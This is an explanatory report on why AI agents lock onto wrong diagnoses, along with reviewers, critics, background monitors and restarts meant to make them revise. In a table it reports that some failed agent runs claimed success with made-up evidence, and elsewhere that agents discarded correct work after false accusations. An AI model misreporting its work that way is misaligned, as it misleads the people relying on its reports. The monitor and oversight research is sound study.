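In one published example, an agent running GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which usually means that a change of folder has worked, so the agent assumed it had succeeded. But it was still outside the repository. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong place, and the mistake stayed hidden until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

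Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6 and describe the failure as invisible for the next 17 steps. But there was a weak cue at step 6, when the agent ran a Git command to create a new branch and again got no output. Git normally prints a confirmation or an error at that point. The run is closer to premature closure than to fixation, because the agent never checked which folder it was in, though a one-word command would have shown this.

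Recovery can still be possible after lock-in. In this example, someone could probably still have moved the finished pages into a repository at step 23. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they know the agents did not recover, but not whether recovery was possible.

### A message that refuted the diagnosis

Another agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, comes closer to fixation. It had to create a shared folder and set its permissions. It first tried sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but the machine didn't have it. The agent concluded from this that it lacked administrator rights, and decided to create the folder without sudo.

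Its next command was to create the folder and, only if that worked, use sudo to add a group of users. The only error reported was that sudo was missing. The machine would try sudo only after creating the folder, so this was strong evidence that the agent could create it. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission. It tried a different location and got the same error twice more, but it kept this diagnosis and eventually created the folder in its home directory, where it was useless. A final listing showed that the administrator account owned the new folder, so the agent had apparently had full rights all along.

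Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7 percent of decisive errors to a false premise like this one, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the machine. Another 24 percent came from missing knowledge and 14.9 percent from neglecting a stated requirement. They attribute only 4.1 percent to an agent continuing despite evidence against its assumption, the category nearest to fixation. But they assigned each run only one cause, the one that began the trouble. An agent can start with an untested assumption and become fixated on it later, as this one did.

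### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in, and counted every step after that point as wasted. Only 18 percent of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in.

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
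| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps in total, but repeating the same approach wasted more steps per run. Runs that repeated an approach wasted about 1.9 times the average number of steps, compared with 1.6 times for runs that repaired the wrong problem.

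Repeating the same approach matches the "this and nothing else" pattern. The wrong-repair category is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say these agents knew something was wrong and kept repairing a misdiagnosed cause. That description would fit an agent that kept one wrong diagnosis throughout, but it might also fit one that went through five, which would be closer to thematic vagabonding. The 24 percent is therefore an upper limit on fixation within that category.

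Some repetition may have little to do with diagnosis. When a command fails, the framework adds both the command and the error message to the model's context. The error gives the model a reason not to try again, but the model can now copy the failed command from its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) compares how likely small models were to write a command before and after seeing it fail. The pull toward copying was a median of seven times as strong as the effect of reading the error, though larger models may copy less. This resembles Xiao and Yu's result with the record of dead-end searches, where the text in the context mattered regardless of who had supposedly written it.

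### Did successful agents listen better?

Making mistakes did not distinguish the failed runs, since 71 percent of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Zhao and colleagues found a large difference in how agents responded. Before recovery became impossible, 92 percent of successful runs answered at least one error signal, compared with 37 percent of failed runs. Signals were about equally common in both groups, appearing in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. (The 92 percent must refer to runs that received a signal, since it is higher than 74.)

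The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A successful run never locks in, so the agent can respond to a signal at any point. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, and the median lock-in came about four steps before the median first visible sign. If half the failed runs with a signal got their first one after lock-in, and the 37 percent includes those runs, then agents responded in 74 percent of the runs where they could have done so in time. The real gap could still be substantial, but its size depends on timing that the published percentages don't show.

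Recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps when they succeeded and 12 when they failed, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a recovery. But this comparison has a similar problem, because a successful attempt ends when the agent fixes the error, whereas a failed one can go on until the run ends. After six steps on a repair, an agent has a reason to recheck its diagnosis but not yet a good reason to give up, because many successful recoveries take longer.

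### Watching a run without knowing the ending

The three marks depend on hindsight. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, then two people reviewed the complete run and chose the final labels. Their agreement on the time marks was at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but some of that agreement may come from anchoring, because both started from the same draft. They also already knew that the run had failed when they decided where it had become hopeless.

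To find out what an observer could have seen at the time, Zhao and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had already locked in. Half the runs had failed, but the model did not know which. It caught 18.2 percent of the cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged at most 8.7 percent of failures before lock-in.

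Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had neglected one of them, raising the share of these problems it caught from 3 to 22 percent. The share rose from 15 to 32 percent for false premises, but only from 38 to 42 percent for problems with the machine itself, presumably because error messages already revealed them.

The monitor's alarms were correct 82 percent of the time. This figure would be lower in ordinary use if fewer than half the runs failed, because a larger share of the alarms would come from healthy runs.

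The detection rate is low partly because of the question the monitor was asked. Lock-in depends on what the agent does later, which no observer can see yet. At step 6 of the website run, a careful reader might have suspected that the agent was in the wrong folder, but could not have known that it would never check. Asking whether the agent is relying on an untested assumption would be a fairer test of the monitor and more useful to anyone who wants to intervene. The result is still a good warning about hindsight, because failures that looked settled to people who had read the whole run mostly did not look settled to a capable model that had read only the beginning.

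### Hard tasks make runs longer

Failed runs can be longer than successful ones even when an agent never gets stuck, because harder tasks take more steps and also cause more failures. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that failed runs were consistently longer, and researchers have often taken long runs as a sign that agents get stuck. But suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 40 on a hard one, whether or not it succeeds. If it solves nine of ten easy tasks and three of ten hard ones, its successful runs will average 25 steps and its failed runs 37.5, which is 50 percent more.

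Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two effects using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software bugs. When they compared each agent's runs across different tasks, failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14 to 112 percent. But successful runs were longer when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63 percent of these tasks.

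When the task is the same, failed runs are therefore not longer than successful ones. This doesn't prove that persistence is harmless, because the second comparison doesn't account for differences between agents. Better agents solve more tasks and may also work more slowly. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 first edited the code after about nine steps on average, whereas one running the much older Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately. Across the 19 agents, those that read more before editing tended to solve more tasks, which would make successful runs longer even if weak agents often got stuck.

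The cleanest test would run the same agent on the same task many times and compare its successes with its failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each combination. Bi and colleagues' repeated trials suggest the test is feasible, since their weaker model often solved a case in one trial and failed it in another.

Zhao's comparisons of successful and failed runs did not hold the task constant either. Harder tasks may produce error messages that are harder to interpret, which would widen the gap between 92 and 37 percent. The shares of wasted steps are less affected because they compare failed runs only with one another. But Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that timed out, so they may have missed agents that repeated themselves until time ran out.

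### The right file and the wrong repair

None of the 19 agents solved some tasks, even though the correct repair was short. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 of these tasks, each fixable by changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten of them, so they were not searching in the wrong part of the program.

One bug was in Matplotlib, a program that draws charts. Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution for display on high-resolution screens. When someone saved a chart and reopened it, Matplotlib saved the doubled value and then doubled it again, so the resolution went from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct repair was three lines that saved the original value. The best agent understood the doubling but spent 61 steps trying to prevent it, editing four files that control the display. The doubling was part of the cause, but the problem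 to repair was the saved value.

In 10 of the 12 tasks, the agents made a similar mistake about where or how broadly to intervene. Their repairs often passed their own tests, because those tests checked for the symptom. It is hard to call these agents fixated, because an agent whose own tests pass has received no evidence against its diagnosis. In another task, the agent found a correct fix and then abandoned it.

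### Telling fixation from repeated work

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tried to detect what they call strategic fixation while agents were still working. Their program compares three consecutive stretches of a run and raises an alarm if they are similar enough. The comparison uses features such as which tool the agent called, how much it wrote and whether an error came back. The program doesn't identify the agent's diagnosis, so it detects repetitive behavior rather than fixation on a particular cause.

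The program raised this alarm in 570 of 1,080 runs by three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another model, Kimi K3, reviewed the 1,841 alarms and judged 1,134 (62 percent) valid. Most of the others were false alarms. Good debugging can also look repetitive, as when an engineer makes progress by changing one line, running the tests and changing another.

Repetition was also a poor guide to which model did best. DeepSeek-V4-Pro triggered 3.40 alarms per 100 steps, compared with 1.82 for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, but it repaired slightly more bugs without assistance (38 of 90, compared with 35). Agents often changed what they were doing after a reminder, but reminders made little difference to the number of successful repairs, which was between 99 and 105 of 270 with them and 101 without. Perhaps the agents stopped repeating themselves without finding a better diagnosis.

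### Abandoning a sound idea

Models can also leave a good line of reasoning too early, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They gave difficult mathematics and science questions to early reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and counted how often each model changed its approach, often with a word such as "alternatively." Wrong answers had 418 percent more changes of approach than right ones and were 225 percent longer.

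In one example, QwQ recognized in its first thought that two equations described ellipses, which was a good start. It then moved through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess. Wang and colleagues measure such waste by finding the first thought that could have led to the right answer and calculating how much text came after it:

underthinking score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens in the answer)

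The first thought ended after 411 of the answer's 7,681 tokens, so the answer scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong answer with no correct thought scores 0, because the model didn't abandon a correct one. The overall score is the average across wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. Two other models, given the right answer, judged which thoughts were correct. In a check on thoughts whose correctness was known, they wrongly accepted about 18 percent of the incorrect ones. If an answer contains six incorrect thoughts and the judging errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 70 percent (1 − 0.818⁶). The errors are probably not independent, and some of the thoughts judged correct surely were, but judging errors alone could account for a large share of the result.

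The 418 percent figure has the same weakness as the lengths of agents' runs, because models changed approach more often on harder problems, which they were also more likely to get wrong. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also reports both patterns, and notes that changing approach is not a fault in itself, since a model has to abandon ideas that don't work.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. They made QwQ less likely to write the words that signal a change of approach, and its accuracy improved without retraining. This suggests that some of the changes were premature. It doesn't show that discouraging change would help a model that is already stuck on a bad idea, and penalizing every change could keep it stuck for longer.

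*SteadyThought* (2026) is more selective, rewarding persistence only when a thought is promising. It favors a continuation that completes such a thought over one that abandons it. But during a live fault, nobody can look up the answer to tell whether a diagnosis is promising, so the model would have to learn to judge this from the evidence.

A model can change approach too often and still fixate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Marjanović and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that changed approach too often, also kept returning to ways of framing a problem that it had already explored. Rudolph's residents did something similar when they jumped between diagnoses but kept coming back to a favorite. Counting changes would miss this kind of fixation because the count doesn't distinguish a new idea from a return to an old one.

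### The strongest models

Most of these results come from models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

This result doesn't show whether the models fixate. They may have settled for their first attempts without ever seeing evidence against them, which would be closer to premature closure. The same models might revise more readily when repairing software, because a bad repair often produces an error message or a failed test and a weak research draft doesn't. To check this, reviewers could mark the models' runs on terminal tasks as Zhao and colleagues did, but they would also need to count the sound repairs that the models abandoned.

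## Reviewers, critics and other ways to make an agent revise

Reminding coding agents that they were repeating themselves changed their behavior but barely affected how many bugs they fixed. An agent with a wrong diagnosis usually needs something new, such as further evidence or a different reader, and the common remedies differ in what they supply.

| Remedy | What changes | What usually stays the same |
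|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The instruction | Model, context and evidence |
| Fresh-context reviewer | The context | Model and evidence |
| Reviewer from another model family | The model and the context | Evidence |
| Adversarial critic | The pressure to revise | Evidence |
| Several agents working separately | The number of separate attempts | Model and evidence |
| List of rival causes | The questions asked, and so the evidence | Model |
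| Restart | The context, and sometimes the machine | Model |

### Asking the same agent again

Self-review needs only another prompt. The Self-Refine method of 2023 had a model criticize and rewrite its own work, and the method's developers reported gains. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback did not improve and often got worse. Tyen and colleagues attributed this to difficulty finding errors, because models could reliably fix a logical mistake once someone showed them where it was. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reviews these results.

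Later work suggests that models are worse at finding mistakes in their own output than in text from other sources. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4 percent of the errors in its own output that it could catch when the same errors came from outside. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" helped models correct themselves, so the problem was not simply a lack of knowledge.

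In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten frontier models often rated an action more favorably when it appeared in their own earlier turn. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weak or absent when another model or a person had produced them. Presenting an action as the model's own therefore can't fully explain the effect. Perhaps the reasoning that led a model to an action convinces it again when it reviews that action, in which case a new context would not fully solve the problem.

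### A fresh context for the same model

A reviewer with a fresh context judges a diagnosis without having followed the reasoning behind it. Newcomers seem to help human teams in this way, but the evidence for models is mixed.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece either with the full history of its production or in a new session containing only the piece. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6 percent and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored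 21.7 percent, clearly worse than a review in a new session.

Song also initially reported a clear advantage over a single same-session review, but withdrew that claim after finding that one batch of results might not be unedited model output. The experiment is also an imperfect test of fixation because Song planted the errors, so the production history contained no reasoning in their favor. A better test would have a model review its own wrong diagnosis with and without the trajectory that led to it.

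More rounds of review don't seem to help. In a follow-up study, *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) let a fresh reviewer ask questions, receive answers and review again. The second round flagged an additional 0.37 real errors and 3.24 false ones per piece.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that giving a model a new context leaves many of its errors uncorrected. Six small vision models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a new context that hid which model had written them. On average, they accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers. After adjustment for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model, when the error was its own. When a model answered again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or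 a compatible wrong answer 79 percent of the time. An engineer who restarts an agent and gets the same diagnosis should not count it as a second opinion.

Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues identified the smallest visible difference between the model's answer and a rival answer, then had a fresh copy of the model look for that difference without showing it either answer. This check removed approval from 2,809 wrong answers and 1,064 right ones.

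### A different model

If the same model tends to repeat its errors, a different one should make a better reviewer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own answers to hard mathematics problems than in other models' answers. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so a second model may become less useful as a check as both improve.

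Tanveer measured both the wrong answers that reviewers help fix and the correct ones they spoil. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, 52 of them correctly. Three reviewers then judged the same answers, and Gemini revised each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
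| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Here the model was too harsh on its own work, whereas Jin's models were too lenient, so sharing a model evidently doesn't always bias a reviewer in the same direction. Self-review looked fairly safe only because the first model ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. It acted on the other three and spoiled the answer each time.

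The gap between 64 and 58 could be due to chance. Also, 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which probably lowered its count of mistaken rejections somewhat. Review raised the average number of tokens per problem from 668 to 2,207 with the same model as the reviewer, and to 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b.

### The arithmetic of a reviewer

Suppose that 30 of 100 diagnoses are wrong. A reviewer challenges 60 percent of the wrong ones and 15 percent of the right ones, and half of all challenges change the outcome. The reviewer then corrects 9 wrong diagnoses and overturns about 5 right ones. If only 10 diagnoses are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 3 and overturns about 7 right ones.

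| Wrong at first | Wrong ones challenged | Right ones challenged | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 10.5 | 9 | 5.25 | 73.75 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 80 |
| 10 | 6 | 13.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 86.25 |

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the general rule. Let p be the share of cases that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful cases that it ruins. Intervention helps only if

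p > d / (r + d)

In the example, r is 0.30 and d is 0.075, so the reviewer helps only if more than 20 percent of the diagnoses are wrong. If a team upgrades its agent and keeps the old reviewer, the error rate could fall below 20 percent without the team noticing, and the reviewer would then make the results worse overall.

The example also favors the reviewer by assuming that every wrong diagnosis that changes becomes right. In Tanveer's experiment, when the first model changed a wrong answer after criticism from gpt-oss-20b, the new answer was also wrong half the time. At that rate, the reviewer would correct only 4.5 of the 30 wrong diagnoses and still turn about 5 right ones wrong.

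Jin's visual check has the same weakness. It caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers that the models had approved and withdrew approval from 12.1 percent of the right ones. By those figures, about 57 percent of the approved answers were wrong. If only 10 of every 100 approved answers had been wrong, the check would, at the same rates, have caught about 2 of them and wrongly withdrawn approval from about 11 right answers.

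Vasudev and colleagues tested their rule with a small critic model that predicted whether an agent would fail. If the predicted risk was above 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic predicted well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But on a question-answering task, the success rate of an agent running MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 percent to 38.5 percent or less. In a household simulation where an agent running Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before adopting it.

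### Critics that argue back

An adversarial critic looks for reasons to reject a diagnosis, so it will challenge some correct ones. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 20 percent of its correct answers. Criticizing the model's reasoning made it abandon far fewer, and none in a test where the criticism didn't suggest that the answer was wrong. The test used only 20 correct answers, so the exact rate is uncertain.

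*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 recent models in the coding tool Claude Code responded to false accusations. Each agent started with verifiably correct work and was then told the work was wrong. The agent could not get the facts needed to check this claim, so it should have kept the work and asked for the missing evidence. Instead, agents damaged correct work in up to 60 percent of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding the saved evidence that supported the work.

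A critic is safer if it names a specific observation that would count against the diagnosis and a way to check for that observation. If nobody can make that check yet, the agent has no new reason to revise its diagnosis.

### Separate analysts and a buried answer

Several agents can also investigate the same fault separately. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, used this approach for failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An incident starts with a recording of several gigabytes and a short ticket, which sometimes includes the reporter's own theory.

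The system first separates the reporter's theory from the reported facts. It then gives every analyst agent a neutral description, a timeline and a summary of the truck's state. Each analyst works in its own session with a different method, such as building a tree of possible causes or tracing the code. Only one analyst sees the reporter's theory, and it has to look for evidence for and against that theory. Finally, the system merges similar hypotheses and ranks them, partly by how many analysts proposed each one.

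In one incident, a truck under a speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp. It had briefly gone too fast, which switched off its search for undrivable terrain, so it could not detect the edge. The reporter noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single agent that saw the whole ticket followed the reporter's theory in all three of its hypotheses. In the multi-agent system, an analyst that saw the excess speed but not the reporter's theory found the real defect.

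In another incident, however, discarding the reporter's theory altogether would have been a mistake, because only the analyst assigned to check it produced the hypothesis that both human experts gave the top score.

The ranking worked against both of these discoveries, each of which came from a single analyst. The system put the first discovery in third place and the other in second. Agreement is useful evidence when analysts work independently, but these analysts all ran Claude Sonnet 5 and read the same prepared timeline. If the timeline omitted a clue, they could all agree on the same wrong cause. Treating their agreement as independent evidence would repeat the mistake of a ward doctor who treats a copied diagnosis as a new opinion. It might be safer to test any hypothesis that explains something the popular one doesn't, even if only one analyst proposed it.

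Across 12 incidents, the system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent. Its median cost per incident was $8.69, and the single agent's was $0.94. A difference of two cases could be luck, and only one incident clearly showed the single agent anchoring on a reporter's theory. The two experts also disagreed about how often the system had found the defect. One accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four.

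### The Solution Investigator Agent

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that keeps an explicit list of rival causes while it questions someone about a technical fault. The paper's example is an apartment water pump that sometimes fails to start.

1. A component called the Diagnostic Reasoner asks one question at a time and proposes a diagnosis, such as a faulty pressure switch.
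2. The Hypothesis Investigator lists possible causes from the original description, then goes through the answers and adjusts a weight for each cause. Before it considers each answer, a Counterfactual Investigator names a finding that would count against the leading cause.
3. If the first two components disagree, the system asks a question that separates their diagnoses. If the rival is a worn starting capacitor, it can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which counts against the switch but doesn't prove that the capacitor is at fault.
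4. The system keeps the Reasoner's diagnosis by default. To replace it, the Investigator must cite an observation that favors its own, and a separate step must verify that evidence.

The weights follow a version of the odds calculation used earlier in this report. The system multiplies each cause's weight by a factor for how well the cause fits the new answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. No factor can be more than twice another. If the switch starts at 3 to 1 over the capacitor, one contrary answer can lower the odds only to 1.5 to 1. This limit prevents a single answer from shifting the weights sharply, but it leaves too much weight on a cause that a finding has ruled out. The limit matters little in practice, because the weights don't decide the final diagnosis, and removing the updates lowered the system's score by less than a point.

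In 100 cases from technical forums, the system averaged 79.2 points out of 100 for closeness to the reported solution. A simpler agent that reasoned and asked questions averaged 72.8, and a model that answered at once averaged 67.3. The system asked 5.2 questions per case, compared with 3.7 for the simpler agent.

Tests that removed parts of the system suggest that looking for contrary findings matters. The score fell to 74.0 without that step and to 76.0 without the final comparison of diagnoses. Listing many possible causes was not enough, since another method recorded 21 hypotheses per case, more than twice as many as this system, and scored only 61.5.

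Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated the faults, played the user and graded the results, which may have favored some methods. But the system's advantage over the simpler agent persisted when two other models did the investigating. In a test of ten cases where the user suggested a wrong cause, the system adopted it in two. The average scores don't show how many correct diagnoses the system abandoned.

### DiagGuard

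Lu and colleagues, who studied agents diagnosing cloud outages, built DiagGuard to counter the families of failures they had found. It adds instructions and tools at three points without changing the agent's model or basic workflow.

Before the investigation, a component called the Verifier has the agent check its plan for evidence that agents often skip or misread. Another component, the Grounder, gives the agent a profile of the data it can search before its first query, which may reveal kinds of evidence it would have overlooked. When the agent drafts its answer, the Verifier has it reconcile the answer with the evidence it has gathered. None of these steps uses the correct answer.

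DiagGuard improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of data, framework and model tested. The largest gain came from an agent that was right only 3.5 percent of the time without it. Lu and colleagues also tested the two components separately on 400 incidents, averaging the results over five runs.

| Setup | Correct cause | Tokens per incident | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
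| Agent alone | 43.5% | 177,000 | $0.09 |
| With Verifier | 47.6% | 344,000 | $0.17 |
| With Grounder | 48.0% | 212,000 | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | 319,000 | $0.16 |

The Grounder was better value, since it improved accuracy about as much as the Verifier for one extra cent per incident. The Verifier improved accuracy even though it amounts to self-review in the same context, which often fails. It probably works better here because it directs the agent to specific evidence instead of asking for another opinion.

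DiagGuard seems to help agents gather evidence more than it helps them interpret it. In a separate set of runs, agents gave up on a source after a tool error or an empty result in 4.7 percent of cases with it, compared with 15.1 percent without it. They misunderstood the data about as often (13.6 percent with it, 11.8 percent without). Much of the improvement may come from better searching rather than from agents dropping a diagnosis they already held.

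### Wink

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to correct coding agents while they work. At regular intervals, a second model reads the agent's trajectory in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. It checks whether the agent has departed from its instructions, is repeating itself or keeps misusing a tool. If it finds a problem, it writes advice, which Wink adds to the agent's context as a reminder. The agent then continues with its old context intact.

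Agents recovered in 90.9 percent of runs with one intervention and 79.1 percent of runs with several, but this is weaker evidence that the interventions worked than it appears. An agent that doesn't recover is likely to trigger another intervention, which moves its run into the group with several. Another model used the 15 steps after an intervention to judge whether the agent had recovered, and the test had no comparison group to show how many agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues note that some had recovered before the advice arrived.

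A 15-day randomized test on live users gives better evidence, and it found much smaller effects. Wink reduced the share of failed tool calls from 5.29 to 5.07 percent. It also cut token use per session by 5.3 percent and engineers' interventions by 4.2 percent. These savings are useful for a large company, but they don't show whether the agents' code was correct more often.

When runs didn't recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice. Wink also monitors for unproductive behavior rather than a false belief about the fault, so an agent that carefully repairs the wrong file might never trigger it.

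### Starting again

A restart removes the early diagnosis from the context, along with anything useful the agent has learned. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested restarts on 30 failed runs. The researchers picked a point in each run, on average step 7, where earlier measurements suggested that starting over would work better than continuing. Fresh attempts from those points succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing.

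Those measurements are not available during an ordinary run. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered success by 7 percentage points, because it also discards runs that are going well. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which continuing beat a cold restart when both had the same token budget. A restart therefore makes most sense when a check has just refuted the diagnosis and the agent keeps returning to it.

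An agent can also keep some of its work. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) saved snapshots of the whole machine so that coding agents could return to a promising point. This helped mainly when the agent's progress was outside its code files, for instance in databases or running services.

Responders can give an agent a new context, but they can't return a live outage to an earlier state, because customers have already placed orders and servers have already failed. The new agent starts with a system that the old one has changed. It needs a record of those changes, or it may mistake their effects for symptoms of the fault. Like a human newcomer, it should see the evidence before it sees the old diagnosis.
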